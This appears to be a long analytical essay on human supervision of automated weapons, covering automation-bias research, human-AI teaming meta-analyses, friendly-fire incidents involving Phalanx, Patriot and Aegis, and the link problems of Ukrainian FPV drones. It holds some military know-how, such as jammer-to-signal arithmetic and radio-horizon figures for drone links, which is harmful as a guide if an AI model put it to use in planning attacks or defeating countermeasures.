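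Telling a soldier how reliable the aid is helps only if he can work out the chance that a figure who doesn't answer its signal is friendly. Suppose nine out of ten friendly soldiers answer and no enemy does. If 50 of 100 figures ahead are friendly, 55 don't answer, and five of those, or 9%, are friendly. If 90 of the 100 are friendly, 19 don't answer, and nine of those, or 47%, are friendly. The aid works equally well in both cases, but a soldier who fires at a figure who doesn't answer is far more likely to be firing at a friend in the second. Displaying "unknown" when a figure doesn't answer is more accurate than displaying "enemy", but the soldier still needs to know how many of the people nearby are friendly.

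Soldiers may not notice whether an aid is helping them. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* found that how reliable an aid must be to help varies a lot with the task. The conditions that strongly changed people's performance had much less effect on their trust in the aid or how hard they felt they were working. Operators could therefore be sincerely mistaken when an army asks them whether a new system is useful.

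### Long watches

The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, but a crew supervising an automatic defence may watch for months without seeing an attack. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth used a clock-watching test to show that people's attention usually starts to slip within the first half-hour of watching for rare signals.

The more reliable software is, the more monotonous it is to supervise. If it makes ten decisions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, it will make an error about once every 100 days. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more reliable software may still be safer overall. If it is wrong 1% of the time and the supervisor catches 30% of its errors, 0.7% of decisions end up wrong. If it is wrong 10% of the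 time and the supervisor catches 70% of its errors, 3% of decisions end up wrong.

Semi-automated cars are a rough parallel to weapons with a human on the loop, because the car steers while the driver watches and can take over. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues. Tesla's president had written a few weeks earlier that he kept missing exits because he was busy with emails and calls. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

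Those crashes don't give an error rate, because nobody counted how often drivers took over in time. Drivers are also untrained customers, whereas air-defence crews train for their job and have officers who keep them alert. But drivers have a stronger reason than most weapon operators to pay attention, because a crash could injure or kill them.

### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to test whether humans and AI together perform better than either alone. It measured each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

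| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | Clearly different from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 | Yes |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | Yes |
| The better of the two, in decisions | −0.27 | Yes |
| The better of the two, in creating content | +0.19 | No |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | Yes |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | Yes |

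Choosing whether to attack is a decision task, and on such tasks people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. People did better with AI than without it, but where the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let A be the machine's accuracy, c the chance that the person corrects one of its errors, and w the chance that she overrules it when it is right. Together they are right in a share of cases equal to

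A + (1 − A)·c − A·w.

She improves on the machine only if c/w is greater than A/(1 − A), which is the break-even rule when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the share of its errors that she corrects must be more than nine times the share of its right answers that she spoils. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio must be more than 99. To achieve this, she needs information the machine lacks, or at least a tendency to make different mistakes, and she has to know when to defer to it.

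An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows how much people's performance depends on knowing when to defer to software. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds using software that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| Software alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with software | 69% | 90% |
| At least one right, if errors are independent | 88% | 95% |

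The last row shows the accuracy people and software could achieve together if the correct answer were chosen whenever either had it, assuming they make mistakes independently. Even in the hotel task, the pair could have beaten the software by 15 points. On the same assumption, when only one of the two was right, participants in that task chose the correct answer about 60% of the time, while always trusting the software would have been right 69% of the time. In the bird task, they chose correctly in about 86% of such cases, while always trusting themselves would have been right in 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own view.

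Soldiers who recognised 84% of tanks against Project Maven's 60% were more accurate than the software, like the people looking at birds. If a gunner's software really scored 98.8%, he would be less accurate than it, like the people reading hotel reviews, and his corrections would probably lower the accuracy of the final decisions.

Reviewers can also become less independent of the software over time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistake after they stopped working with it, and extended the mistake to ambiguous cases. An analyst who learns what a rocket launcher looks like from the software's labels may agree with the software because they have learned its mistakes.

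The same researchers later studied this question for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. The 2024 analysis is also closer to target recognition, which mostly uses classification software.

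Both analyses somewhat underrate the combinations because they compare each pair with whichever partner scored higher, and luck will have helped some of those partners, as it may have helped the best planning tool in DASH-3. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Judged by overall accuracy, the careful reviewer made the results worse when half of the objects were hostile, even though she prevented four out of five wrong attacks.

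### Approval or veto

In nearly all these experiments, the machine advised and the person decided, which engineers call management by consent. A human on the loop has only a veto, which they call management by exception. If the person does nothing, the weapon holds fire under management by consent but fires under management by exception.

Suppose the supervisor decides in time in a share q of cases. When she does, she stops wrong attacks with probability c and correct ones with probability r. The share of wrong attacks that go ahead is q·(1 − c) if each attack needs her approval, and 1 − q·c if attacks proceed unless she vetoes them. The table uses q = 80%, c = 50% and r = 5%.

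| | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Correct attacks lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before firing | 40% | 24% |
| Veto | 60% | 4% |

Both differences are 20 points, the share of cases she didn't decide in time. If her attention and judgement are the same under both arrangements, the choice between them affects only those cases. According to the break-even table, if she hasn't decided in time, the weapon should fire in response to the missile alarm in open war and at the rocket launcher about to fire. It should hold fire for the peacetime alarm and, by a narrow margin, for the strike on the house.

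Her attention is unlikely to be the same, however. Under a veto she mainly watches, and long watches have their own problems, so q may fall. Kahn and colleagues also note that psychologists have found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Under a veto, letting a wrong attack proceed is inaction, while stopping a correct one is an act she would have to answer for, so she has a reason to stay silent when in doubt. With approval, though, a person who has to press a key for every target can learn to press it without looking.

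Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer requiring the operator's approval to relying on a veto, except when there is almost no time, because approval keeps the operator engaged. Cowen is a psychologist and Williams a retired US Navy captain, and their argument is plausible, but they don't test it. None of the experiments above compares the two arrangements either. In a laboratory comparison of three aids for supervising a control system, people relied too much on all three, but had trouble resuming manual control only with the most automated one. This suggests that approval alone won't eliminate automation bias, and that a veto adds a further problem if the operator has to take over after using it.

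### Training, displays and workload

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues asked people to plan missile strikes with an automated aid, expecting them to rely on it more when hurried. Under time pressure, people used the aid significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. Cummings's earlier work on a display for controllers who redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight had found a potential for automation bias, and more automation didn't necessarily improve the controllers' performance. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) treats the design of such displays as an ethical matter as well as a technical one, because it can affect who seems accountable for a decision.

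One popular remedy for overtrust is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Their own results give reason to doubt that it helps much, because their participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke and most still dropped it when the robot disagreed. Answering first seems to help only if the person has something to check again afterwards.

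Giving the analyst something to check the system's output against looks more promising. Civilians with a guide to aircraft shapes probably abandoned a correct answer about one time in three, whereas Holbrook's participants, who had only their memories to rely on, reversed well over half of their answers. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the difference is consistent with a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently. An analyst looking at a house might use a second sensor or the previous day's video to do this.

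Displaying the software's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, AI assistance improved people's performance over working alone by more when it came with explanations. That could be because they followed good advice more often, so it doesn't show that they caught more errors. Stated reliability can affect trained people, though. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate. Relying on such labels would therefore help cadets if the labels were accurate, but mislead them if a manufacturer overstated its system's reliability.

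Dividing the work may be better than having the person repeat the machine's job. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't show that the division caused the improvement. The US Navy divides work this way on its aircraft carriers. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle better and a correction by the pilot makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. With a weapon, software might similarly handle tracking and aiming while the person finds out who is in the targeted building.

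Cowen and Williams recommend regular practice with simulated critical events to counter boredom. A commander could go further by inserting known errors into the software's ordinary proposals, with a safeguard that prevents any attack based on them. This would give the operator something to find and measure how often she finds it. If she caught 20 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate would probably lie between about 26% and 54%, a wide range but far better than a guess. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real mistakes. They also carry a risk on a warship, where a crew that has seen many planted alarms may mistake a real missile for another planted alarm.

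## The combat record of automatic air and missile defences

Crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves for more than four decades. The US Navy sent its first Phalanx guns to sea in 1980, and the US Army fielded the Patriot missile system in 1984. Their record shows how people behave when facing real missiles after weeks on watch, which no laboratory can reproduce. But nobody designed it as an experiment, and the public learns far more about disasters than about uneventful days.

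### Phalanx

*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy centre that tests these guns, describes them as a ship's final line of protection, built for responses that "exceed human reaction times". Phalanx is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with two radars mounted above it, one to search the sky and one to track objects. The computer checks whether each object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether its course could take it into the ship. If all three are true, the gun turns towards the object and, once it is in range, fires up to 75 rounds a second.

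The tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target. If the rounds are passing two metres to the left of the missile, the computer moves the aim two metres to the right and measures again. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. A human gunner corrects his aim in much the same way by watching his tracer, but far more slowly. Even the computer can make only a few corrections, because a round needs about a second to travel a kilometre. The gun is effective out to roughly 1.5 km, which a missile covers in five seconds at 300 metres a second and in less than two at 900.

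In manual mode, the computer still searches for, tracks and evaluates targets, but it only recommends firing, and an operator must press the button. A switch therefore determines whether the gun has a person in the loop or on the loop. Newer versions also have a camera that lets an operator aim at small boats and slow aircraft.

Phalanx doesn't send IFF queries. It classifies objects only by how they move, so a friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship can look like a missile. Kunstmann notes that the Navy designed the gun as a standalone defence. It can therefore keep working when a data link fails, but information elsewhere on the ship that an approaching aircraft is friendly won't stop it from firing unless a person acts on it. Crews have to keep friendly aircraft away from the gun or take it out of automatic mode when they are near.

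The gun's best-known success came on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used it to shoot down a cruise missile. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had fired the missile into the Red Sea, and American officials said it came within about a mile of the ship. The ship's longer-range defences had not stopped it, and there was hardly any time left for another attempt. The gun was designed for this situation, but one interception is too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

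Most Phalanx accidents have happened when something harmless met the computer's criteria. In 1989 the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone in an exercise, then fired again as the wreck fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of reflective material, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff, hitting the Missouri with four rounds.

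A faster gun would have done the same damage sooner. The computer on each ship did not have data on where friendly ships were in relation to its line of fire. A person could have supplied this information, but only beforehand, by blocking fire in those directions. In a third accident, in 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had caused the accident by ordering fire too early. Both airmen ejected safely.

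The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the Iraqi missile that had alarmed the Missouri's crew. Michael Riley, an officer on the Gloucester, had about a minute to decide whether a radar echo was a missile or an American A-6 returning from the coast by a familiar route. He decided it was a missile and fired. He was right, although he couldn't at first explain how he had known. The psychologist Gary Klein later studied the decision and suggested that Riley had noticed when the echo first emerged from the coastal clutter, which depends on the object's height. It's a good example of expert judgement, but investigators would have called the same decision a guess if the echo had been an A-6.

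### Trophy

Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks and other armoured vehicles, has even less time to react than Phalanx. Four flat radars cover all sides of the vehicle. When one detects a rocket or missile, a computer calculates whether it will hit, and the system fires only if it will. It turns a launcher and fires a burst of small metal projectiles to destroy the warhead a short distance away. As the time budget showed, a rocket launched from 100 metres away can arrive in a third of a second, which is too fast for a tank commander to approve the shot, even if he is ready to press the button.

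By the break-even rule, requiring human approval here would prevent nearly every correct engagement and catch almost no mistakes. The harm from a false alarm is also limited because the system aims its burst close to the vehicle, though it could still kill a soldier walking beside the tank. The commander can prevent that by deciding, minutes before any rocket appears, to keep infantry at a distance or switch the system off.

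Trophy destroyed its first missile in combat in March 2011, near the Gaza Strip, and the Israeli army has since credited it with saving many crews. The figures on its performance come from the army that uses it and the company that sells it. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israeli tanks. The early versions of Trophy offered little protection from above, despite their speed, because the designers hadn't planned for this threat.

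### A gun on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.

This is the clearest case for an automatic setting, but the crew's trouble began well before the last few seconds. An American radar aircraft had reported the jet, and the frigate's crew had tracked it for some time. Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and they hadn't attacked an American warship before, so nobody treated this one as urgent. The missiles were launched from more than 30 km away and would have taken over a minute and a half to arrive, but the crew didn't realise the jet had fired until a lookout saw a missile coming.

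The Phalanx gun in automatic mode might have stopped at least one missile. However, on that class of frigate it stands at the stern, where the ship's superstructure blocks its fire forwards, and the missiles came from ahead, so the captain might have had to turn the ship as well. A better-informed person who treated the jet as a possible attacker could have turned the ship, switched on the gun and prepared decoys in the minutes before the launch.

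The crew had misjudged the danger because most Iraqi jets were harmless. If 99 out of 100 are harmless, a watchkeeper who relaxes about every one will be right 99 times and lose the ship the other time. An automatic gun suits this problem because it responds to the missile rather than the jet, and harmless jets don't make it less alert.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot defends an area, not just one ship or tank, and friendly aircraft that it must not shoot down fly through that area all day. Its batteries can fire at aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

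According to Hawley, an engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space, where nearly everything on its radar would have been a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among jets returning to base. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they fail in unusual or ambiguous situations. In early guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

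Crews stopped following the guidance in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that left too little time for semi-automatic engagements. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode and afterwards reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the risks in a 1992 paper, but says it had no effect.

The first shootdown came during the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22 March 2003. A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be under attack. It sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

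A British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the simpler IFF modes, which might have given it a second chance to identify the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it couldn't compare its track with anyone else's. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered such missiles worldwide and not just those Iraq might have had. The battery's crew had trained on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

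Better shared data would very probably have saved the Tornado. A working link to a headquarters that knew the return routes of British aircraft could have resolved the doubt in seconds. A faster machine wouldn't have helped, since the machine had already misidentified the aircraft with a minute to spare. A better-informed crew might also have wondered why an Iraqi missile was following a coalition return route, but a minute is short for that, and holding fire against a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

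After this loss, commanders wanted crews to check each target again before firing, so they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode then couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

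The missile was a PAC-3, which uses its own radar to home in on its target during the final approach. With no ballistic missile there, it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

The person whom the commanders had put in the loop approved the shot without knowing it, because he either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A display that read "ready means fire" might have prevented the death more easily than better radar or more vigilance. Army investigators recommended a reprimand because he didn't stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crew were shooting at what the system had classified as a ballistic missile and had no clear sign that an aircraft was involved.

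Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the causes further back. Tests had shown for years that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never covered this. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Hawley quotes the investigations' description of an Army culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system "without question". The Army's board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training shouldn't operate such a deadly system.

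These crews showed the same automation bias that researchers find in laboratory volunteers, but the crews' superiors had taught it to them. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked Hawley's laboratory how anyone could be vigilant at the right time. Hawley doubts that training alone can achieve this. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

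His analysis has two weaknesses as evidence. He had predicted trouble eleven years earlier, so he had a reason to see his prediction confirmed. Nobody tested whether well-trained crews would have held fire when shown the same tracks. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended more of a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training with confusing scenarios that include surprises.

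The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, made the first change immediately. It withdrew the batteries' permission to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for every shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before such approval can be given, and he thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the rule did no harm.

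The Army later made more measured changes. It modified the software, added oversight to engagement decisions, and taught trainees to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley reports that the Army didn't substantially lengthen the training, and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when operational tests departed from the script. His account ends in 2017, so it doesn't cover how crews have performed since.

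Hawley doesn't want to abolish automatic mode. He says people who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive together, and insisting on it can be as serious a mistake as trusting the machine too much.

### What Aegis crews do differently

The Navy's Aegis system also has automatic modes, but its crews decide in more detail when the ship may use them. Before entering dangerous waters, they write rules, called doctrine statements, that set which tracks the computer treats as threats. These rules can use a track's speed, height, direction or IFF reply. One rule might let the ship fire by itself at anything fast and low coming from a hostile coast, while firing at any other track still needs a person's approval. The crew can also block all firing with a single switch.

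Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, compared Patriot and Aegis crews in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In his account, Patriot crews in 2003 had handed their judgement to the machine, while Aegis crews used automation to carry out decisions they had already made. If so, an Aegis captain who switches to automatic has already exercised judgement, as had the officer who studied the valley before launching her drone.

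Scharre bases his comparison on interviews and a visit to a training centre, not on measured error rates. The two jobs also differ, because an Aegis captain commands the ship under attack and trains with the crew for months, while a Patriot battery belongs to a chain of command that may include another service. Two of the worst mistaken shootdowns in the Navy's history involved Aegis cruisers whose captains decided to fire.

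### USS Vincennes

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, less than 14 months after the attack on the Stark. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the ship's captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis had measured the aircraft correctly. Recordings that Navy investigators recovered from the ship show an airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. But men in the control room reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. One operator also picked up a military IFF reply. It probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to the airport's distance while the airliner flew on. Another sailor looked for the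 flight in an airline timetable and missed it.

The investigators concluded that stress and expectation had led the crew to distort the data. The crew had heard warnings about Iranian F-14 fighters, were already in a gunfight, and knew what had happened to the Stark. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after the aircraft became a concern. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, the captain tracked the same aircraft and judged it wasn't a threat.

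A display that showed the word "climbing" in large letters might well have helped, because the displays gave height as a number, and an operator had to remember the previous number to see the trend. The necessary data was already on board, but the captain needed a report that matched it, and perhaps another minute. A machine that fired faster would not have helped. The incident is the strongest example on record of a computer being right while people were wrong, and it supports letting software challenge a person's decision to fire. It only weakly supports letting software make that decision, since a computer that measured height perfectly would still have needed the right rule for acting on the measurement.

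### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake about the Navy's own jets. The ship was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and its captain was in charge of air defence for the whole group. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the sequence of events in Universal Time on 21 December 2024, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

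| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 6 to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network between ships and jets, fails |
| Evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders send strike jets to intercept drones and missiles |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning F/A-18s; the first crew ejects before theirs hits |
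| 11:25 p.m. | A lawyer on the group's staff notices friendly tracks where a missile is supposed to be, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Almost five minutes afterwards | The officer in charge of the staff's watch gives no order to hold or cease fire |

The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target after the pilot lit his afterburners, and nobody died in the incident. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

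The crew had several reasons to be confused. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's IFF had failed in several ways and that the people on watch didn't know. The cruiser's main radar covered a smaller area until shortly before the engagement because a helicopter was landing. The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. People on the cruiser believed all the friendly jets had already landed, according to Air Force Times, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

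Not knowing that the IFF had failed may have mattered more than the failure itself. Suppose one in ten unidentified objects approaching the ship is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. If the IFF works and 95% of friendly jets reply, an object that doesn't reply has a 69% chance of being a missile. If the IFF has failed, nothing replies, and the chance is still 10%. An operator who thinks the IFF is working will be far too confident that the object is a missile, even if he reasons correctly.

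The Navy blamed people as well as equipment. Investigators wrote that the captain's decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little training together, too little "forceful backup" from the captain's crew, and a lack of cohesion across the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. The admiral in command should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose. The Navy relieved the captain a little over a month after the shootdown.

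An automatic system using the same faulty IFF and the same wrong labels could have fired at both jets, and perhaps at the third. Better data sharing would very likely have saved the aircraft, since the carrier was expecting them and the lawyer could see friendly tracks. A better-informed captain would at least have known that he couldn't rely on a missing IFF reply. TWZ reports that the IFF problem wasn't confined to this ship and that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. The Navy also introduced 15 training measures, and neither these nor the spending had much to do with reaction speed.

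### Three F-15s over Kuwait

The most recent case is also the least clear. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks and that the cause was under investigation.

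"Air defences" could mean a missile battery on the ground or a fighter. Unnamed people familiar with the incident soon pointed to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, also citing unnamed sources, that one pilot fired three missiles. Specialists who studied images of the incident also thought an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the F-15s, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), a Brazilian aviation report published in late September.

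No official finding had confirmed this by early October. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire without identifying who fired or why. The incident belongs with the Vincennes and the Gettysburg as a human mistake if a pilot fired, and with Patriot if investigators eventually blame a ground battery in automatic mode. Using it now as proof that people are worse or better than machines means relying on anonymous sources.

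If the press reports are right, the Kuwaiti pilot could have made two checks. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the first step is to query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, the second is to go and look at it. He thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. But nobody has said publicly whether the F-15s' IFF was on or what the Kuwaiti pilot had heard from his controllers. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so Kuwaiti forces had good reason to expect another attack.

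A faster machine would have helped only if it also identified the jets correctly. A shared picture showing American aircraft on Kuwaiti screens seems the most likely remedy. A pause after the first missile might have saved the second and third jets, if the same pilot fired at all three. The Gettysburg's crew also fired a second time so soon that nobody had realised what was wrong with the first shot.

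### Why these incidents don't give error rates

Counts of these cases would be of little use for comparing automatic weapons with weapons that people control, because the error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Hawley reports that American Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in 2003, two of which hit friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

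| Two shootdowns divided by | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | about 41,000 | about 0.005% |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | millions | less than 0.0002% |

All three shares are correct. The first is the share of shots that were wrong, so Patriot's precision was 82%. The last is closer to a false-alarm rate. These two shares differ so much because there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and few Iraqi missiles. Eleven engagements are a tiny sample. If each had an independent and equal chance of being wrong, the true share of wrong engagements could plausibly be from 2% to 52%.

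Even less data is available for cases in which people decided. Nobody has published how many unidentified tracks cruiser captains in the Gulf and the Red Sea examined and correctly left alone. A correct decision to hold fire may leave only a line in a log, whereas a wrong shot can lead to a 152-page investigation report. The captain of the Sides correctly held fire, and his decision is well known only because another ship fired.

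Automatic systems and human operators also face different conditions. A sensible captain keeps Phalanx out of automatic mode when friendly helicopters are nearby, so people handle the ambiguous cases. If they make more mistakes, the reason may be that their cases are harder, not that they are less able. The comparison can also be biased against automatic mode, because crews turn to it in the heaviest attacks, when even a perfect system may run out of time.

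To compare automatic systems and human crews fairly, a navy would have to record every track that either assessed as a possible target, along with the setting, the time available, the IFF status and what the object turned out to be. It could then test crews and software on the same recordings. Navies already record much of this, as the tapes from the Vincennes show, but they seldom publish it.

A clean record is weak evidence too, especially for newer weapons such as interceptor drones. If a system has let 300 friendly aircraft pass without attacking any, this shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1% (three divided by the number of aircraft). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 friendly aircraft to pass safely in conditions like those of the next war.

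## Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack themselves

Nobody has published a count of how many attack drones in Ukraine hit their targets. Such a count could provide a much larger sample than the record of air defences, since Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024 alone, while American Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in 2003. The best-known figures are estimates by people who use or sell the drones, and they mostly describe better steering, with a person still choosing the target.

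### How a pilot loses the drone

The usual attack drone at the front is a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Its pilot flies it into the target using live video from a camera in the nose, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Most of these drones send video and receive the pilot's commands by radio. The radio link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, where small corrections matter most.

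Pilots can lose the radio link as a drone descends, partly because the ground blocks the signal. The formula for a ship's radar horizon also works for a drone's radio. If the pilot's antenna is 5 metres up and the land is flat, the link can reach about 50 km when the drone is at 100 metres, but only about 15 km when it is at 2 metres. Hills, buildings and trees shorten both distances, so a pilot can follow a truck for kilometres and then lose the picture as the drone drops behind the last row of trees.

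Jammers make this worse by transmitting noise on the frequencies the drone uses. If a jammer is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter and nothing blocks either signal, then at the drone

noise / signal = (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)².

A drone 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from the jammer receives 100 times as much noise as signal. At 250 metres from the jammer, it receives 1,600 times as much. Radios can reject a lot of noise, for example by hopping between frequencies, so a link may survive at 1 km from the jammer and fail at 250 metres.

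CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukraine's own drones. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 12.5 seconds to cross the last 250 metres. A truck at 40 km/h moves about 140 metres in that time, so a drone that just keeps flying straight will miss it.

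Operators also told CSIS about signal delays of two to three seconds, far longer than the half-second measured for the remotely driven car. The pilot of an FPV drone has to steer it by hand constantly, and may be tired, cold and under attack. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the Hornet attack drone's Starlink satellite connection.

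Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot instead of using radio. Jammers don't affect the cable, but it adds weight and can snag. Jamming is therefore a good reason to replace the radio link or the pilot's steering, but not necessarily to replace the pilot altogether.

### How the lock works

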